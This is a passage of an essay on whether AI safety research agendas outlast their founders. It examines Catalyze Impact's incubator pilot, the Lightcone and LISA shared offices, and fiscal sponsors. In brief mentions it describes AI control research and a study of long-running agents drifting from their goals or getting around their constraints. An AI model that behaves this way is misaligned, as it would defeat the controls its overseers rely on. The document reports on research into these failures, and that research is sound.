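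The Center on Long-Term Risk, one of the older groups in the field, offers some support. According to a summary of its 2025 review, it stabilized its leadership after major transitions. In the same year it refocused its research on AI personas and on safe Pareto improvements, which are ways of changing how parties bargain so that none of them ends up worse off. The organization survived changes in leadership, but because it refocused its research, it is weak evidence that an agenda can survive them too.

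The organization also has to grow slowly enough for new people to learn. One reply to Kidd made this point about the whole field, where newcomers need time to absorb what others know before they can pass it on. An organization that hired eight people in its second year could have plenty of staff by its sixth but nobody who had learned how the founder chooses problems.

The greater difficulty is that the founder may not stay for six years. With the illustrative 25 percent chance of leaving each year, a founder has a 56 percent chance of still being there after two years, but only an 18 percent chance after six. Most organizations would lose their founders before they stopped depending on them. If the yearly chance of leaving were 10 percent, the chance of staying six years would be 53 percent. The supporters' reply therefore holds only if founders stay much longer than the 25 percent rate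 implies, or train a successor in the first two or three years, when they have the least time for it.

Running an organization might keep a founder in place out of loyalty to the staff, or it might wear the founder out sooner. Studying only the organizations that reach their sixth year can't show which is true, because in most of them the founder stayed or the succession worked. A fair test has to start with everyone who set out to found an organization at about the same time, including those who gave up.

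## What became of the organizations incubated in London

Catalyze Impact's pilot program, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025, is the closest thing to such a test. Eleven organizations went through it together, with the same advisers and access to the same donors, and about 20 months have passed since it ended. The test is imperfect because fewer than half of the eleven clearly grew out of one researcher's agenda. Catalyze also published its list at the end of the program, so it omits anyone who gave up earlier without founding something.

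### How the pilot worked

When Catalyze Impact first sought money for the program in 2023, it planned to assess research proposals as well as people. Its staff would pick promising proposals and send them to a panel of experts with differing views, who would judge whether each had a clear path to impact and could grow. Researchers would need a strong academic or engineering record and some aptitude for managing research, and generalists would need about two years of project management experience. Catalyze saw a medium risk of attracting fewer than seven suitable researchers with a promising proposal.

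By the time applications opened in 2024, Catalyze Impact had added a third kind of participant, all-rounders with some of both skills. Applicants had to bring a preliminary plan or agenda, or be willing to work with someone who had one.

The first phase took place online in November and December. Participants tried out possible co-founders by working on joint projects, and developed their proposals. At the end, they decided whether to commit to the next phase with the co-founder they had found, and Catalyze decided whether the team was ready. The second phase took place in January at LISA's office in London, where teams began building their organizations, prepared to raise money and met mentors during office hours. They could also ask for a stipend.

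Pitches to funders followed in early February. Catalyze Impact had set up one group for people able to donate at least $15,000 a year to nonprofits, and another for people able to invest at least $20,000 a year in companies. Donors could choose for themselves or defer to an experienced grantmaker, and nobody had to give. A nonprofit round would include three to six proposals and take each member 2 to 10 hours. That is little time to understand several research agendas, so many donors probably relied on their impression of the founder or on Catalyze's selection.

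Catalyze Impact originally budgeted $635,000 for up to 20 participants to spend two months in London. Accommodation and stipends made up $295,000 of this, and Catalyze's salaries another $139,000. If it raised less than the full budget but at least $260,000, Catalyze planned to try a cheaper version. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, half of that minimum, and it went ahead with what Bos called an "adjusted version". More money may have arrived before November, so the pilot's final cost is uncertain. The time in London shrank from two months to roughly one, although Catalyze had argued that time together in person would help participants judge whether they suited each other as co-founders.

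A small pilot had some advantages. Ryan Kidd, who gave Catalyze a small grant in 2023 and advised it without pay, doubted that the field had enough senior research talent to produce many viable organizations right away. He recommended a minimal program to test founder quality and funder interest before anyone paid for a large one. Because money was short, the pilot ended up close to what he had suggested.

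### What participants reported

Catalyze Impact reported in an autumn 2025 job advertisement that its pilot had attracted over 200 applicants and incubated eleven organizations. It also said participants reported that the pilot had either enabled them to found their organization or accelerated their progress by an average of 11 months.

In an update from around mid-2025, Bos had described the same figure more simply, as an average acceleration of about 11 months. The difference matters because a founder who would never have started without the program has no obvious number of months to report. Catalyze might have left these founders out of the average or asked them for a number anyway.

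Even founders who would have started anyway have to guess how long it would have taken. These founders gave their guesses to the organization that had trained them and introduced them to donors, which may have led them to overestimate the time they saved. The group is also so small that a few people can determine the average. If nine founders answered 3 months and three answered 35, the average would be 11 months, but most of the group would have gained only 3.

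Catalyze also asked participants to compare the program with how they would otherwise have spent their time. The share who rated it at least three times as valuable was 66 percent at the end of the online phase and 85 percent at the end of the London phase. People who got little from the online phase or found no partner were less likely to continue, which may explain some of the increase.

The founders' more concrete statements are better evidence. Jai Dhyani, who founded Luthien, recalled that he had no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit when he started. Within three months of the program's end, he had more than a year of runway. Ronak Mehta of Coordinal Research said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze, and credited the mentors, networking and co-founder matching. Both men had graduated from MATS, though, and might have found funding another way. Catalyze Impact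 presented both organizations as promising examples, so other founders may have had worse experiences.

Some organizations had also begun before the pilot. TamperSec, which builds devices that detect physical tampering with AI chips, had employed its founder full-time since September 2024 and had support from three other programs and funders. Netholabs, which records the brain activity of mice to model whole brains, was already planning its third animal research facility when the pilot ended. Catalyze accurately introduced the eleven as "organizations that participated" in the program. The later claim that the program incubated eleven organizations makes it easier to assume that it created all of them.

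Evidence is missing on what happened to similar people whom Catalyze turned down. Some of the more than 200 applicants must have narrowly missed a place. Catalyze could have contacted them a year later and asked whether they had founded an organization, how much they had raised and whether they were still working on the same problem. It could also have filled the last few places by lottery, which would have made the comparison fairer.

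Even then, eleven organizations would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose that 8 of the 11 survived for two years, compared with 4 of 11 founded by near-miss applicants. If chance alone had divided the 12 survivors between the groups, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five. Catalyze would need to follow several cohorts to learn much about whether its program helps organizations last.

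### How the results compare with Catalyze's targets

Catalyze wrote down its targets in 2023, before it knew who would take part, so they are a stricter standard than the ratings. The most ambitious target was for 30 percent of the organizations to each raise over $1 million within a year, which meant at least four of the eleven.

The target looked out of reach as soon as the founders announced how much they wanted to raise. TamperSec sought up to $2 million, and Netholabs sought investors without naming a sum. The other nine each asked for $700,000 or less. If funders had met every request in full, at most two organizations would have passed $1 million, and meeting the rest of the target would have depended on later funding rounds.

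The first grants were much smaller than the amounts sought. According to Catalyze Impact, members of its donor group gave nearly $190,000 to Luthien, which had sought $500,000, and $15,000 to Wiser Human, which had sought $400,000. They gave $110,000 to Coordinal, which combined two of the eleven organizations, whose founders had separately sought a total of $500,000. The three grants total about $315,000, which would cover roughly nine months of Wiser Human's spending if it spent the $400,000 it sought over a year.

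The one-year deadline passed around February 2026. A month later Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations, most of which had raised "6 or 7 figures", according to a copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. That range runs from $100,000 to just under $10 million, so all of the organizations that raised these amounts could have missed the target. These figures also combine organizations from the pilot with later ones. Outsiders could check the nonprofits' funding in funders' grant lists and charities' accounts, but companies often keep their investors' terms private.

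The research target, four conference papers or something comparable within two years, is easier to check because the conferences publish their programs. The deadline is February 2027, so it is too early to say the target has been missed. But it suits only the organizations that could succeed by publishing machine learning papers. Those don't include More Light, which was set up to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, or the AI Leadership Collective, which planned a fellowship for those companies' employees.

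Catalyze also wanted at least three in five participants to find a co-founder through the program and still be working with them four months after it ended. It is doubtful that the program met this target because, although it centered on matching founders, at least seven of the eleven organizations on the launch list had only one founder. One of these founders, Jacques Thibodeau, was still looking for money to bring in three technical co-founders.

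A generous count still comes close to the target. Catalyze named 14 founders across ten organizations, and the eleventh, Aintelope, described itself as a team. Seven of the 14 had a co-founder at launch. Thibodeau and Mehta later founded Coordinal together, bringing the total to nine, or 64 percent. But this count includes people who may have known each other before the program and leaves out any participants who never founded anything. Mehta is the only founder in the published results who credits the matching. If he and Thibodeau were the only successful match, the figure would be 2 in 14.

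Only Catalyze can check whether it met its remaining targets, such as participants making at least 20 useful contacts and more than 80 percent being willing to recommend the program.

### The eleven organizations since the pilot

The table lists the founders and plans from Catalyze's introduction of the cohort, along with later news. An entry from 2025 describes the organization at that time and does not cover any later changes.

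| Organization | Founders at launch | Did one person's agenda come first? | Latest status, with date | Did the original work continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Theory | Sahil | Yes | Early 2026: a community called Groundless develops the ideas | Yes, with more people |
| Anchor Research | Diogo Cruz | Yes | Early 2025: first testing framework built | Under way at that date |
| Aintelope | A team | Partly, as a shared project | Early 2025: preparing simulations | Under way at that date |
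| Thibodeau's unnamed startup | Jacques Thibodeau | Yes | Became part of Coordinal, which has closed | For a time, at Coordinal |
| Lyra Research | Ronak Mehta | Partly | Became part of Coordinal, which has closed | For a time, at Coordinal |
| Luthien | Jai Dhyani | No, it applies another group's research | Mid-2025: over a year of runway | Under way at that date |
| Wiser Human | Francesca Gomez, Seb Ben M'Barek | No | Mid-2025: first donations received | Under way at that date |
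| TamperSec | Jonathan Happel | No, a hardware product | Early 2025: two versions built | Under way at that date |
| Netholabs | Catalin Mitelut, Christian Larsen, Jamie Boyd | Unclear | Early 2025: seeking investors | Under way at that date |
| More Light | Jay Ready | No, a support service | Early 2025: helping one insider and several witnesses | Under way at that date |
| AI Leadership Collective | Rupi Sureshkumar, Cecilia Callas | No, a fellowship | Mid-2025: funding for a communications project | Apparently not |

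Luthien and Wiser Human both work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they turn out to have harmful goals. Several research groups work on this problem, so the field's interest in it doesn't depend on Dhyani, Gomez or Ben M'Barek. If either organization closed, the work would probably continue elsewhere. The two are therefore less useful for testing whether incubation can preserve a personal agenda.

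Three of the eleven changed a great deal within months of the pilot. Thibodeau and Mehta merged their projects. Callas no longer described a fellowship; she and her co-founder had raised seed money for an AI safety communications project and had "a clear direction". Early changes like these are common in startups and may show that the founders were learning. They also mean an organization can keep its founders and funding while giving up the plan Catalyze selected.

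### Live Theory gains other researchers

Live Theory is the best evidence of an agenda spreading beyond its founder. Sahil, who began it, wants to change how researchers apply an idea from one setting to another. Researchers usually state what the settings have in common as a general theory or formula, then fill in the details of each new case. Groundless illustrates this with a mass email that leaves a blank for each guest's name. A language model could instead write each guest a different email from one set of instructions and some facts about the guest.

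Sahil hopes to treat theories in the same way. For example, nobody has found one formal definition of deception that works both for researchers who study a model's inner workings and for those who test its behavior. He would instead have AI models adapt the underlying idea to each setting. At the end of the pilot, he was seeking $100,000 to $500,000 to support about four full-time researchers and developers, who were already giving the project much of their time.

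Some of the people who took up the agenda came from Autostructures, a project that Sahil and a colleague ran at AI Safety Camp, an online research program. The project ran from January to April 2025, overlapping with the pilot, and its members kept working on Live Theory afterward. Prasad's *Groundless Alignment Residency 2025* lists three tools that they were building, each with its own developers. One maps a conversation as it unfolds, another helps people notice AI output that is only superficially relevant, and the third lets people share and adapt ways of viewing a text.

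Money was much scarcer than Sahil had hoped. Prasad wanted $30,000 for the group to live and work together for three or four weeks, probably in India, and had raised nothing in the previous 12 months. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was enthusiastic about the agenda, gave $15,000. That could pay for a short residency but not for the staff Sahil had described.

The research continued anyway, and in November *Live Conversational Threads* (Adiga, 2025) presented a working prototype of the conversation tool. Users mark a promising idea as they talk, and an AI model later turns it into a formal statement suited to a particular problem. Adiga expected the mathematical validity of these statements to improve, so researchers couldn't yet rely on the tool. But he explained the theory at length in his own words and had extended it in his own direction, which an assistant who only ran Sahil's experiments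 couldn't have done.

Groundless then invited applications for three AI Safety Camp projects, including Autostructures, to run from January to April 2026. By then, the agenda had a way to recruit newcomers each year, even without a large payroll.

None of this yet shows that the agenda can continue without Sahil, because he was still working on it. Adiga thanked him for working closely with the group throughout, and nobody has had to decide what Live Theory means without him. The incubator's contribution is also hard to separate from the camp's. Catalyze may have helped Sahil plan and present his work, but Adiga traced his own involvement to Autostructures. Teaching an agenda to newcomers in an annual research program may do more to make it last than helping its originator set up an organization.

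### Anchor Research and Aintelope

Anchor Research began more like the one-person agendas that depend on grants. Diogo Cruz had noticed in his safety research that most tests of AI agents are short, while companies were starting to let agents run for longer. An agent might pass every short test but, after several days, drift from its goals or find a way around its constraints. Cruz wanted to run agents for days or weeks and look for patterns that preceded such failures.

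By the end of the pilot he had built a first framework for these tests. He was working through a fiscal sponsor in the United States and had no website. He sought $50,000 to $200,000, mainly for more researchers and longer experiments, a budget that would perhaps let him hire one or two people. Catalyze named no one else at Anchor, so at launch Anchor could legally employ a successor but had no obvious candidate.

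The agenda itself looks easier to hand over than Live Theory. Cruz stated two fairly clear questions, how agents drift from their goals over time and whether they accidentally break free of constraints, and planned to make his tools available to anyone. A competent outsider could run the same tests and argue about the results. If Anchor closed, another group could take up its questions without absorbing Cruz's way of thinking, and might well be studying them already.

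Aintelope had more people from the start, with backgrounds ranging from neuroscience to computer science. The team wanted to find out whether the mechanisms that make humans and other animals cooperate could also make AI systems safe. Steven Byrnes studies a similar subject at Astera, but Aintelope planned to test its ideas by simulating agents with built-in drives. For example, something like fear might make an agent explore more carefully, and a drive to keep its needs in balance might stop it from using up a shared resource. The team also hoped to study whether social norms and something like maternal bonding could prevent betrayal and power-seeking.

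It planned to spend a year, on a budget of $475,000, building the simulations and measuring the resulting behavior, and to produce two or three papers by the end of 2025. The following year, it would use the results to design a way of controlling AI agents through such drives. A staged plan like this helps new staff see what comes next, and a team that already shares the agenda should survive one departure better than Anchor would.

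But the second stage depends on the first, so the agenda is vulnerable to a gap in funding. If money ran out after the simulations, the papers would preserve the results, but the team would have to find other jobs before anyone had tried to use those results for control. Having several researchers may help Aintelope survive the loss of a founder, but keeping them together also costs more than supporting Cruz alone would.

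### Choosing gaps instead of agendas

Catalyze Impact has since changed what it looks for. In autumn 2025, it planned to run several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at "critical gaps" in AI safety, and wanted to help founders choose a direction as well as find money and partners. It also planned to open an American office by the end of the year and strongly preferred new staff to live in the Bay Area.

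By March 2026, Catalyze was concentrating on support tailored to each founder, according to the copy of its website in Longterm Wiki. It still offered stipends, mentors and introductions to co-founders and funders, but its first offer was now help finding "the highest-impact AI safety problem to tackle". It also invited people who were only considering founding an organization to get in touch.

In the pilot, someone in every team was supposed to arrive with at least a preliminary plan. Under the newer approach, a capable founder can arrive without one and choose a problem with Catalyze's help, which is a further step away from Bos's first plan to support independent researchers. Founders still make the final choice, and the new offer doesn't rule out bringing an established agenda, so Catalyze has added the search for gaps to the older approach without fully replacing it.

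The change could make new organizations less dependent on their founders. If several funders and researchers agree that a problem needs attention, a board has more people to approach when the founder leaves. A founder who picked the problem from a list of gaps may also have less unwritten reasoning to pass on than someone who has spent years developing an unusual theory.

A program that begins by asking what the field needs does less for the agendas most at risk under personal grants. It will tend to favor problems that others can already describe, such as testing agents over long periods. Live Theory would have been hard to identify as a gap, because few people outside Sahil's circle were looking for a new way to make theories. Researchers with stranger ideas may have to rely on funders who trust them personally, as Ngo did with Groundless, or on newcomers willing to learn the agenda before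 anyone can pay them.

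## What shared offices in Berkeley and London did for small research groups

Newcomers usually learn an agenda by spending time with people who already work on it. A shared office could make this easier, because an independent researcher would sit near other researchers every day instead of arranging a weekly call. If that researcher left, someone at the next desk might know the work well enough to continue it. An office can also spare people the trouble of finding a desk, a meeting room and lunch. This convenience would probably help them get more done, but it would not make the research more likely to continue after they left.

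How much a shared office adds to an agenda's continuity depends on how often a neighbor is willing and able to take over. If a lone researcher has, for illustration, a 25 percent chance of leaving each year, the chance that they are still working on the agenda after three years is 0.42. If a neighbor takes over with probability *r* when the researcher leaves, the agenda's chance of surviving is 0.42 + 0.58*r*. That is only 0.48 when *r* is 0.1, but 0.71 when *r* is 0.5. Unlike an indispensable co-founder, a neighbor can't make the agenda less secure, because nothing depends on the neighbor until the researcher leaves.

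### The Lightcone Offices

The best-documented shared office opened in Berkeley in August 2021. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, set it up for people working on existential risk, including many alignment researchers. Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund led Lightcone. He and his colleague Ben Pace described the project in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

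The organizers didn't know at first whether people wanted a shared office, so they rented space from WeWork and had it running in three weeks. An ordinary lease would have taken longer to arrange and committed them for one or two years. They then spent about a year working out where to move permanently, and often wanted to be able to leave within two months. As a result, they paid about 1.5 times as much rent as they needed to.

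Rent came to about $70,000 a month, food and drink to about $35,000, and contractors to about $5,000. Habryka valued the time Lightcone's own staff spent on the office at around $75,000 a year. These costs totaled about $1.4 million a year and had reached roughly $2.3 million by the time the office closed in March 2023.

A reader writing online about Lightcone's 2022 finances put the offices' operating costs at $3 million, more than twice what the monthly figures imply for one year. The $3 million appeared in a discussion of Lightcone's income, so it may have been raised for a longer period than the office lasted, or it may have covered other expenses such as furniture. The monthly figures are also estimates, but they are better evidence of what the office cost to run.

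Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and partygoers, but only about 100 or slightly more had nearly permanent access. Dividing the monthly cost by 100 gives about $1,100 per regular user, of which $350 was food. Members apparently paid little or none of this, so the office added substantially to the smaller personal grants. The full $1,100 would have been 28 percent of Arun Jose's $3,900 monthly grant, but only 6 percent of Alexander Turner's $18,300.

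### Why Lightcone closed them

Lightcone announced the closure in late January 2023, about eight weeks before the last day. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had supported Lightcone in 2022, had collapsed that November. But Habryka gave loss of trust, not lack of money, as his reason for closing.

He had assumed that effective altruists, rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and alignment researchers were roughly on track to solve the most important problems. If so, the best thing Lightcone could do was help them do more of what they were already doing. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse made him doubt it much more. By January, he thought the office was likely enough to be making the world worse that he couldn't justify the effort.

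Some of his doubts were about alignment research itself. He suspected that training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique that alignment researchers had helped develop, had made the models more commercially useful and drawn investment into AI. He also thought that people worried about AI had played a large part in founding the leading AI companies. If he was right, an office could do harm by helping its members get more done. He said he was uncertain about much of this, and his doubts concerned the whole field, so they are weak evidence about whether the office served its members well.

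Several researchers told Habryka that they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley or getting some social distance from its AI community, though he didn't know whether their work had improved. He also felt pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, gave in to it, and later called this "probably a terrible mistake". An office that selects people partly for being pleasant company may exclude some researchers with unusual agendas, who have the hardest time finding colleagues elsewhere.

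Pace had a similar worry about admissions. Over the previous year, he had often chosen people because they had a major funder, widely read research, or some other sign of good standing in the community. He no longer trusted those signs. One member told him it was often hard to tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or was trying to learn what got rewarded.

Pace also had practical reasons. Lightcone was developing a second site, and he thought he needed to be in an office at least one day a week, and ideally half the time, to understand how well it was working. And an office is hard to experiment with, because its managers mostly promise people a desk and then leave them alone.

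### Few new collaborations

Pace's observation most relevant to continuity was that there were "few new projects from collaborations in the space", except between people who already had a long history. He thought most members did not invest much in one another and hadn't formed the common spirit he had hoped for. He wasn't sure why, but he suggested it was partly because members did much of their socializing elsewhere, so the office was only part of their lives.

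This was one organizer's impression, given while explaining the decision to close the office. He did not count projects or compare the office's members with similar people working elsewhere. Nineteen months is also a short time for strangers to meet, build trust, find money and start a project together, and some projects may have begun after the office closed. On the other hand, he had been watching for this kind of result and had good reason to hope for it.

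He did name exceptions. John Wentworth ran sessions called Framing Practica, Alex Mennen gave math talks, and the people working on shard theory, Turner's agenda at the time, seemed to be working together in the hope of doing something remarkable. Wentworth and Turner already had established agendas and reputations, so these examples suggest that an office works best when it gives an active originator a place to teach. They are weaker evidence that sharing an office is enough to produce successors. In the simple model, *r* may have been fairly high for a few well-known agendas and close to zero for the rest.

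MATS also used the office, and its participants came for two and a half months. Pace thought this was a lot to offer people he hardly knew, and would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and then invest more in a smaller number. The workshop would be worse for continuity, because in four days someone can find out whether an agenda is interesting but would struggle to learn how its originator chooses problems.

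The closure produced some evidence in the office's favor. Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organizations based there and 13 other people for about 45 minutes each. He learned of several good effects he hadn't known about and came away more hopeful about building similar things. He didn't list the effects, so they might have been lasting collaborations or just pleasant working conditions.

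### What replaced the offices in Berkeley

The three organizations that had their main office at Lightcone were FAR (now FAR.AI), Encultured (an AI startup), and AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. Pace offered to introduce members to WeWork so they could rent rooms directly, at $1,000 to $6,000 a month depending on the number of desks. He thought eight weeks was enough time for the organizations to make new plans and for MATS mentorships to continue without disruption.

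FAR later ran its own office, FAR.Labs, in downtown Berkeley. In February 2024, Fox and colleagues listed it as one of the centers that LISA resembled. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, visitors can use the office free for up to four weeks. Longer-term members pay enough to cover its operating costs, and they get lunch and dinner, a desk with a large monitor, and the use of an event space for 50 people.

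Coefficient Giving made a $280,000 grant for the FAR.Labs office, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. The same amount would have run the Lightcone Offices for about two and a half months. FAR.AI also has a $12 million grant from Coefficient Giving for awards to outside researchers.

FAR.AI has survived as an organization and kept some of its research subjects. In 2023 its own researchers were studying the robustness of AI systems. It now also pays outside researchers to work on the subject, including one who studies how to protect aligned models against attempts to undo their training. But FAR already had several lines of research and its own leadership when it lost its desks at the Lightcone Offices, so the offices contributed little to its survival, and its survival isn't evidence of what happens to an agenda when its originator leaves.

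It is less clear how losing the office affected AI Impacts and Encultured. A founder's new idea, a funder's decision, or many other things could have caused any later change in their research. Moving to another building would be unlikely to make an organization drop its central question.

Constellation, another Berkeley office, was already open when Lightcone decided to close its own. Fox and colleagues grouped it with FAR.Labs and LISA as a place that could support new researchers, organizations and agendas. In October 2022, however, Habryka thought that the two Berkeley offices, along with the field's growing money and status, had made its inner circles worse, and he worried about being left out of them.

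Lightcone had planned to move the shared offices into the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it had bought, but instead turned the hotel into Lighthaven, which mainly hosts conferences and other events. In early 2025, a reader asked why Lightcone was now prioritizing what looked like a more lavish version of a project it had suspected of doing harm.

Lightcone answered that it now charged for most things because it thought free benefits had encouraged people to flatter the staff. It now preferred to charge even when this prevented some worthwhile arrangements. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's team, worked at Lighthaven permanently, compared with more than 100 at the old offices, and Lightcone expected this group to grow very slowly. It also hosted large events that brought in people from neighboring fields, which it thought made Lighthaven less insular.

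These changes deal with most of Habryka's and Pace's complaints, but they mean that Lighthaven does little of what the offices did for small groups. A researcher on a six-month grant can attend a conference there and meet possible collaborators, but would need a desk somewhere else.

### LISA's office in London

LISA opened in September 2023, six months after Lightcone closed its offices. Its first tenants included Apollo Research, Leap Laboratories and BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. Others at LISA worked remotely for employers such as Anthropic or universities including Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh. They already had salaries and colleagues, so the office mainly gave them a better place to work.

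By early 2025, LISA's residents included Apollo, BlueDot, six training or incubation programs, and individuals affiliated with more than 50 other organizations, according to its advertisement for a chief executive. The office is still open in 2026. LASR Labs, a research program that will use it from January to April 2027, lists Apollo, Tarbell (which supports journalism about AI), and a policy institute among the organizations currently there.

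The wider the range of agendas LISA supports, the less likely anyone there is to sit near someone who could take over their research. A journalist or policy researcher might help an alignment researcher reach a wider audience, but could not normally run the next experiment.

LISA's first plans included some ways around this. Its research fellows were to meet its research director every two weeks for criticism and mentoring. After a year, the director would probably understand why a fellow had chosen certain problems and dropped others, and could explain this to the fellow's successor. But one director can follow only so many agendas, and might also leave. LISA also planned to act as a fiscal sponsor and employer for new groups, which would have given them legal continuity. A year later, it still described the office as its primary project.

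The programs that rent space there may do more to spread agendas. At LASR, each team of three or four participants writes a paper under an experienced researcher. Participants spend the first week assessing possible projects before choosing one, which gives them some practice in judging which questions matter. They then have 12 weeks for the research. LASR reports that 90 percent of its past participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and that many have kept working with their supervisors.

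LASR's program can bring researchers to a supervisor's agenda, much as AI Safety Camp did for Live Theory. This is a more direct way to create successors than waiting for neighbors to talk over lunch. However, LASR's supervisors come mostly from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo and leading universities. An independent researcher would have to become a supervisor to benefit, which probably requires a fairly strong reputation. The shared office makes the teaching easier to arrange, but LASR could hold its program in another building, because it is the supervisors and participants who pass on an agenda.

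LISA has also had to become less dependent on its founders. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, which summarizes company filings, lists three members of the original team, James Fox, Mike Brozowski and Christian Smith, as resigning from the board on the same day in July 2024. Fox and Brozowski stayed at LISA and were still its research and operations directors in early 2025. When they resigned from the board, LISA was preparing to become a charity, and it became one on January 14, 2025, according to *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. English charities face strict limits on paying their trustees, so the two men probably gave up their seats to remain on the staff.

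A month after it became a charity, LISA was advertising for its first chief executive, at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000. Its two directors had led it until then, with a full-time staff of five. The new chief executive would answer to the trustees and take on much of what founders usually do, such as raising money, setting the organization's direction and deciding which new members and organizations to admit.

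The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees for LISA in 2026. Ryan Kidd is the only one who was on the team that announced LISA. Another trustee, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, has experience of a similar office in Berkeley. The chair, Charles Ciumei, is a senior barrister, and the newest trustee joined in the spring.

A shared office should be easier to hand over than a research agenda. Its managers negotiate leases, choose members and keep the building running, and many people outside AI safety know how to do most of this. A new chief executive can also ask the tenants what they need. LISA could therefore stop depending on its founders within a few years, while many of the projects inside it still depend on theirs.

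### If LISA's main funder withdrew

LISA lets a limited number of short-term visitors use its office for free and charges long-term residents rates that depend on their circumstances. In 2024 it invited people who could not afford the fees to get in touch anyway. Coefficient Giving has covered much of the remaining cost.

The largest grant was £1,268,000 for general support in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). The funder, which has since changed its name, had given £563,600 in July 2024. It also made a two-year grant of £640,000 for the coworking space and another of $237,000 for general support. The four grants total about $3.4 million, more than the Lightcone Offices seem to have cost altogether.

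LISA has at times had little cash in reserve. At the end of June 2024, just before the £563,600 grant, it had about £26,000 in the bank, roughly a quarter of the lowest salary it later offered a chief executive. Its net assets were about £303,000, and some of the difference may have been money it was about to receive. An office with that little cash could not promise its tenants eight weeks to find somewhere else unless it could collect more money quickly. LISA has raised far more since then, so its position may now be stronger.

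LISA advertised for a chief executive who would find more donors and develop other sources of revenue, so it evidently saw the need. Charging residents is the obvious way to raise revenue. If residents pay half the costs and the funder pays the rest, the office can survive the funder's withdrawal by doubling its fees, but if they pay only a quarter, it has to quadruple them.

Even that may understate the problem, because some of the tenants have the same funder. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave £1,256,600 to Arcadia Impact for several projects, including LASR, which rents space at LISA. So some of the tenant income that looks independent may come indirectly from Coefficient Giving.

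Suppose an office costs £100,000 a month, with half coming directly from its main funder and half from residents, and £20,000 of the residents' money comes from projects that the same funder supports. If the funder stopped supporting only the office, the gap would be £50,000. If it left AI safety altogether, those projects might close too, and the gap would be £70,000. The remaining residents would have to pay £100,000 instead of £30,000 for an office with fewer people. Some would leave, which would raise the fees again.

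Some tenants would suffer more than others. An organization with its own income, such as Apollo, could rent rooms elsewhere, as Lightcone's tenants could rent from WeWork. A training program could move its next session to another city, although participants who can't easily get American visas might lose their place. Independent researchers would suffer most, particularly if their grants came from the same funder, because they could lose their income and workplace together. They could apply to FAR.Labs in Berkeley, but Coefficient Giving has supported that office as well.

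Lightcone's tenants faced a different danger. Lightcone closed the office because it had lost faith in what it was doing, and having several funders would not have prevented that. A board independent of the founders might have looked for someone else to run the office, and LISA now has trustees who could do this. The effect of a closure on the research would depend on what people had learned before it. Colleagues who already worked on an agenda together could continue in a rented room, but an independent researcher who had only eaten lunch with the others would be working alone again.

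## What fiscal sponsors keep going and what they cannot

A researcher who loses office space can work at home, but a project without a legal entity to host it may be unable to accept a grant or pay anyone. LISA once planned to provide both office space and a legal host. Fiscal sponsors provide the legal host. In principle, they are better placed than an office to keep a project going after its leader leaves, because they hold its money and often employ its staff.

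### How a sponsorship works

Researchers often look for a sponsor when a funder wants to support them but can give only to a public charity. According to the *FAQs* of Ashgro, a sponsor that specializes in AI safety, private foundations and donor-advised funds are the grantmakers most likely to have this rule. Convergence Analysis, another sponsor in the field, asks applicants for a short description of the project, its funder and its timeline.

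The lead and the sponsor then sign an agreement on responsibilities and reporting. The funder pays the sponsor, which deducts a fee and uses the rest for the project's salaries and bills. The sponsor must also make sure the project spends the money properly and follows nonprofit rules, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025).

Agreements take two common forms. In comprehensive sponsorship, which specialists call Model A, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor. Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) gives one sponsor's terms, under which the sponsor has complete control over the project, employs its leaders and staff, and bears full legal liability for what they do.

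A sponsor can instead pass grants on to a separate entity. In Aspiration's *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement*, a sample contract, the sponsor's board decides that a project furthers the sponsor's own charitable purposes and sets up a restricted fund for it. The sponsor then grants the money the fund receives, minus an administrative charge, to an unincorporated nonprofit that manages the project.

| | Project inside the sponsor | Sponsor passes on grants |
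|---|---|---|
| Holder of the money | The sponsor | The sponsor at first, then the separate entity |
| Employer of the staff | The sponsor | Normally the separate entity |
| Owner of the research, unless a contract changes this | The sponsor | Normally the separate entity |
| Who can appoint a new lead | The sponsor | The separate entity |

If the lead of a Model A project resigns, the sponsor keeps the money and should still use it for the purpose the donors intended. The sponsor also still employs the remaining staff. It keeps unpublished code and data unless the agreement provides otherwise, so the lead might need permission to use them in a new job. This matters less in alignment research than at a startup, because alignment researchers publish much of their work and the most valuable part is often what the lead knows.

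### Ashgro and the cost of a legal home

Ashgro generally uses Model A. It looks for AI safety projects that are too small to run their own charity or may be temporary. Its two examples of a good fit are an independent technical researcher with a grant and the leader of a new five-person AI policy group. Ashgro accepts projects from most countries, and project leads can check their remaining money online.

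Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, complexity and number of employees. A project with $150,000 in revenue would pay $7,500 to $15,000. If it spends $10,000 a month, the difference between the two rates would cover about three weeks of work.

The lead also has to budget for employment costs, including the 7.65 percent in payroll taxes that an American employer pays on most salaries. If the whole $150,000 went toward employing one person, it would cover a salary of about $132,000 at the lower fee or $125,000 at the higher one, before health insurance or computing.

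A small project would probably pay more to handle its own administration than it would pay a sponsor. Suppose that accounting, legal advice and tax filings for an independent charity cost $20,000 a year. A 10 percent sponsor fee is cheaper until the project raises $200,000 a year, and a 5 percent fee is cheaper until it raises $400,000. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* lists both cost and control among the drawbacks, and a larger project has more reason to care about both.

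Ashgro's tax filings suggest strong demand:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
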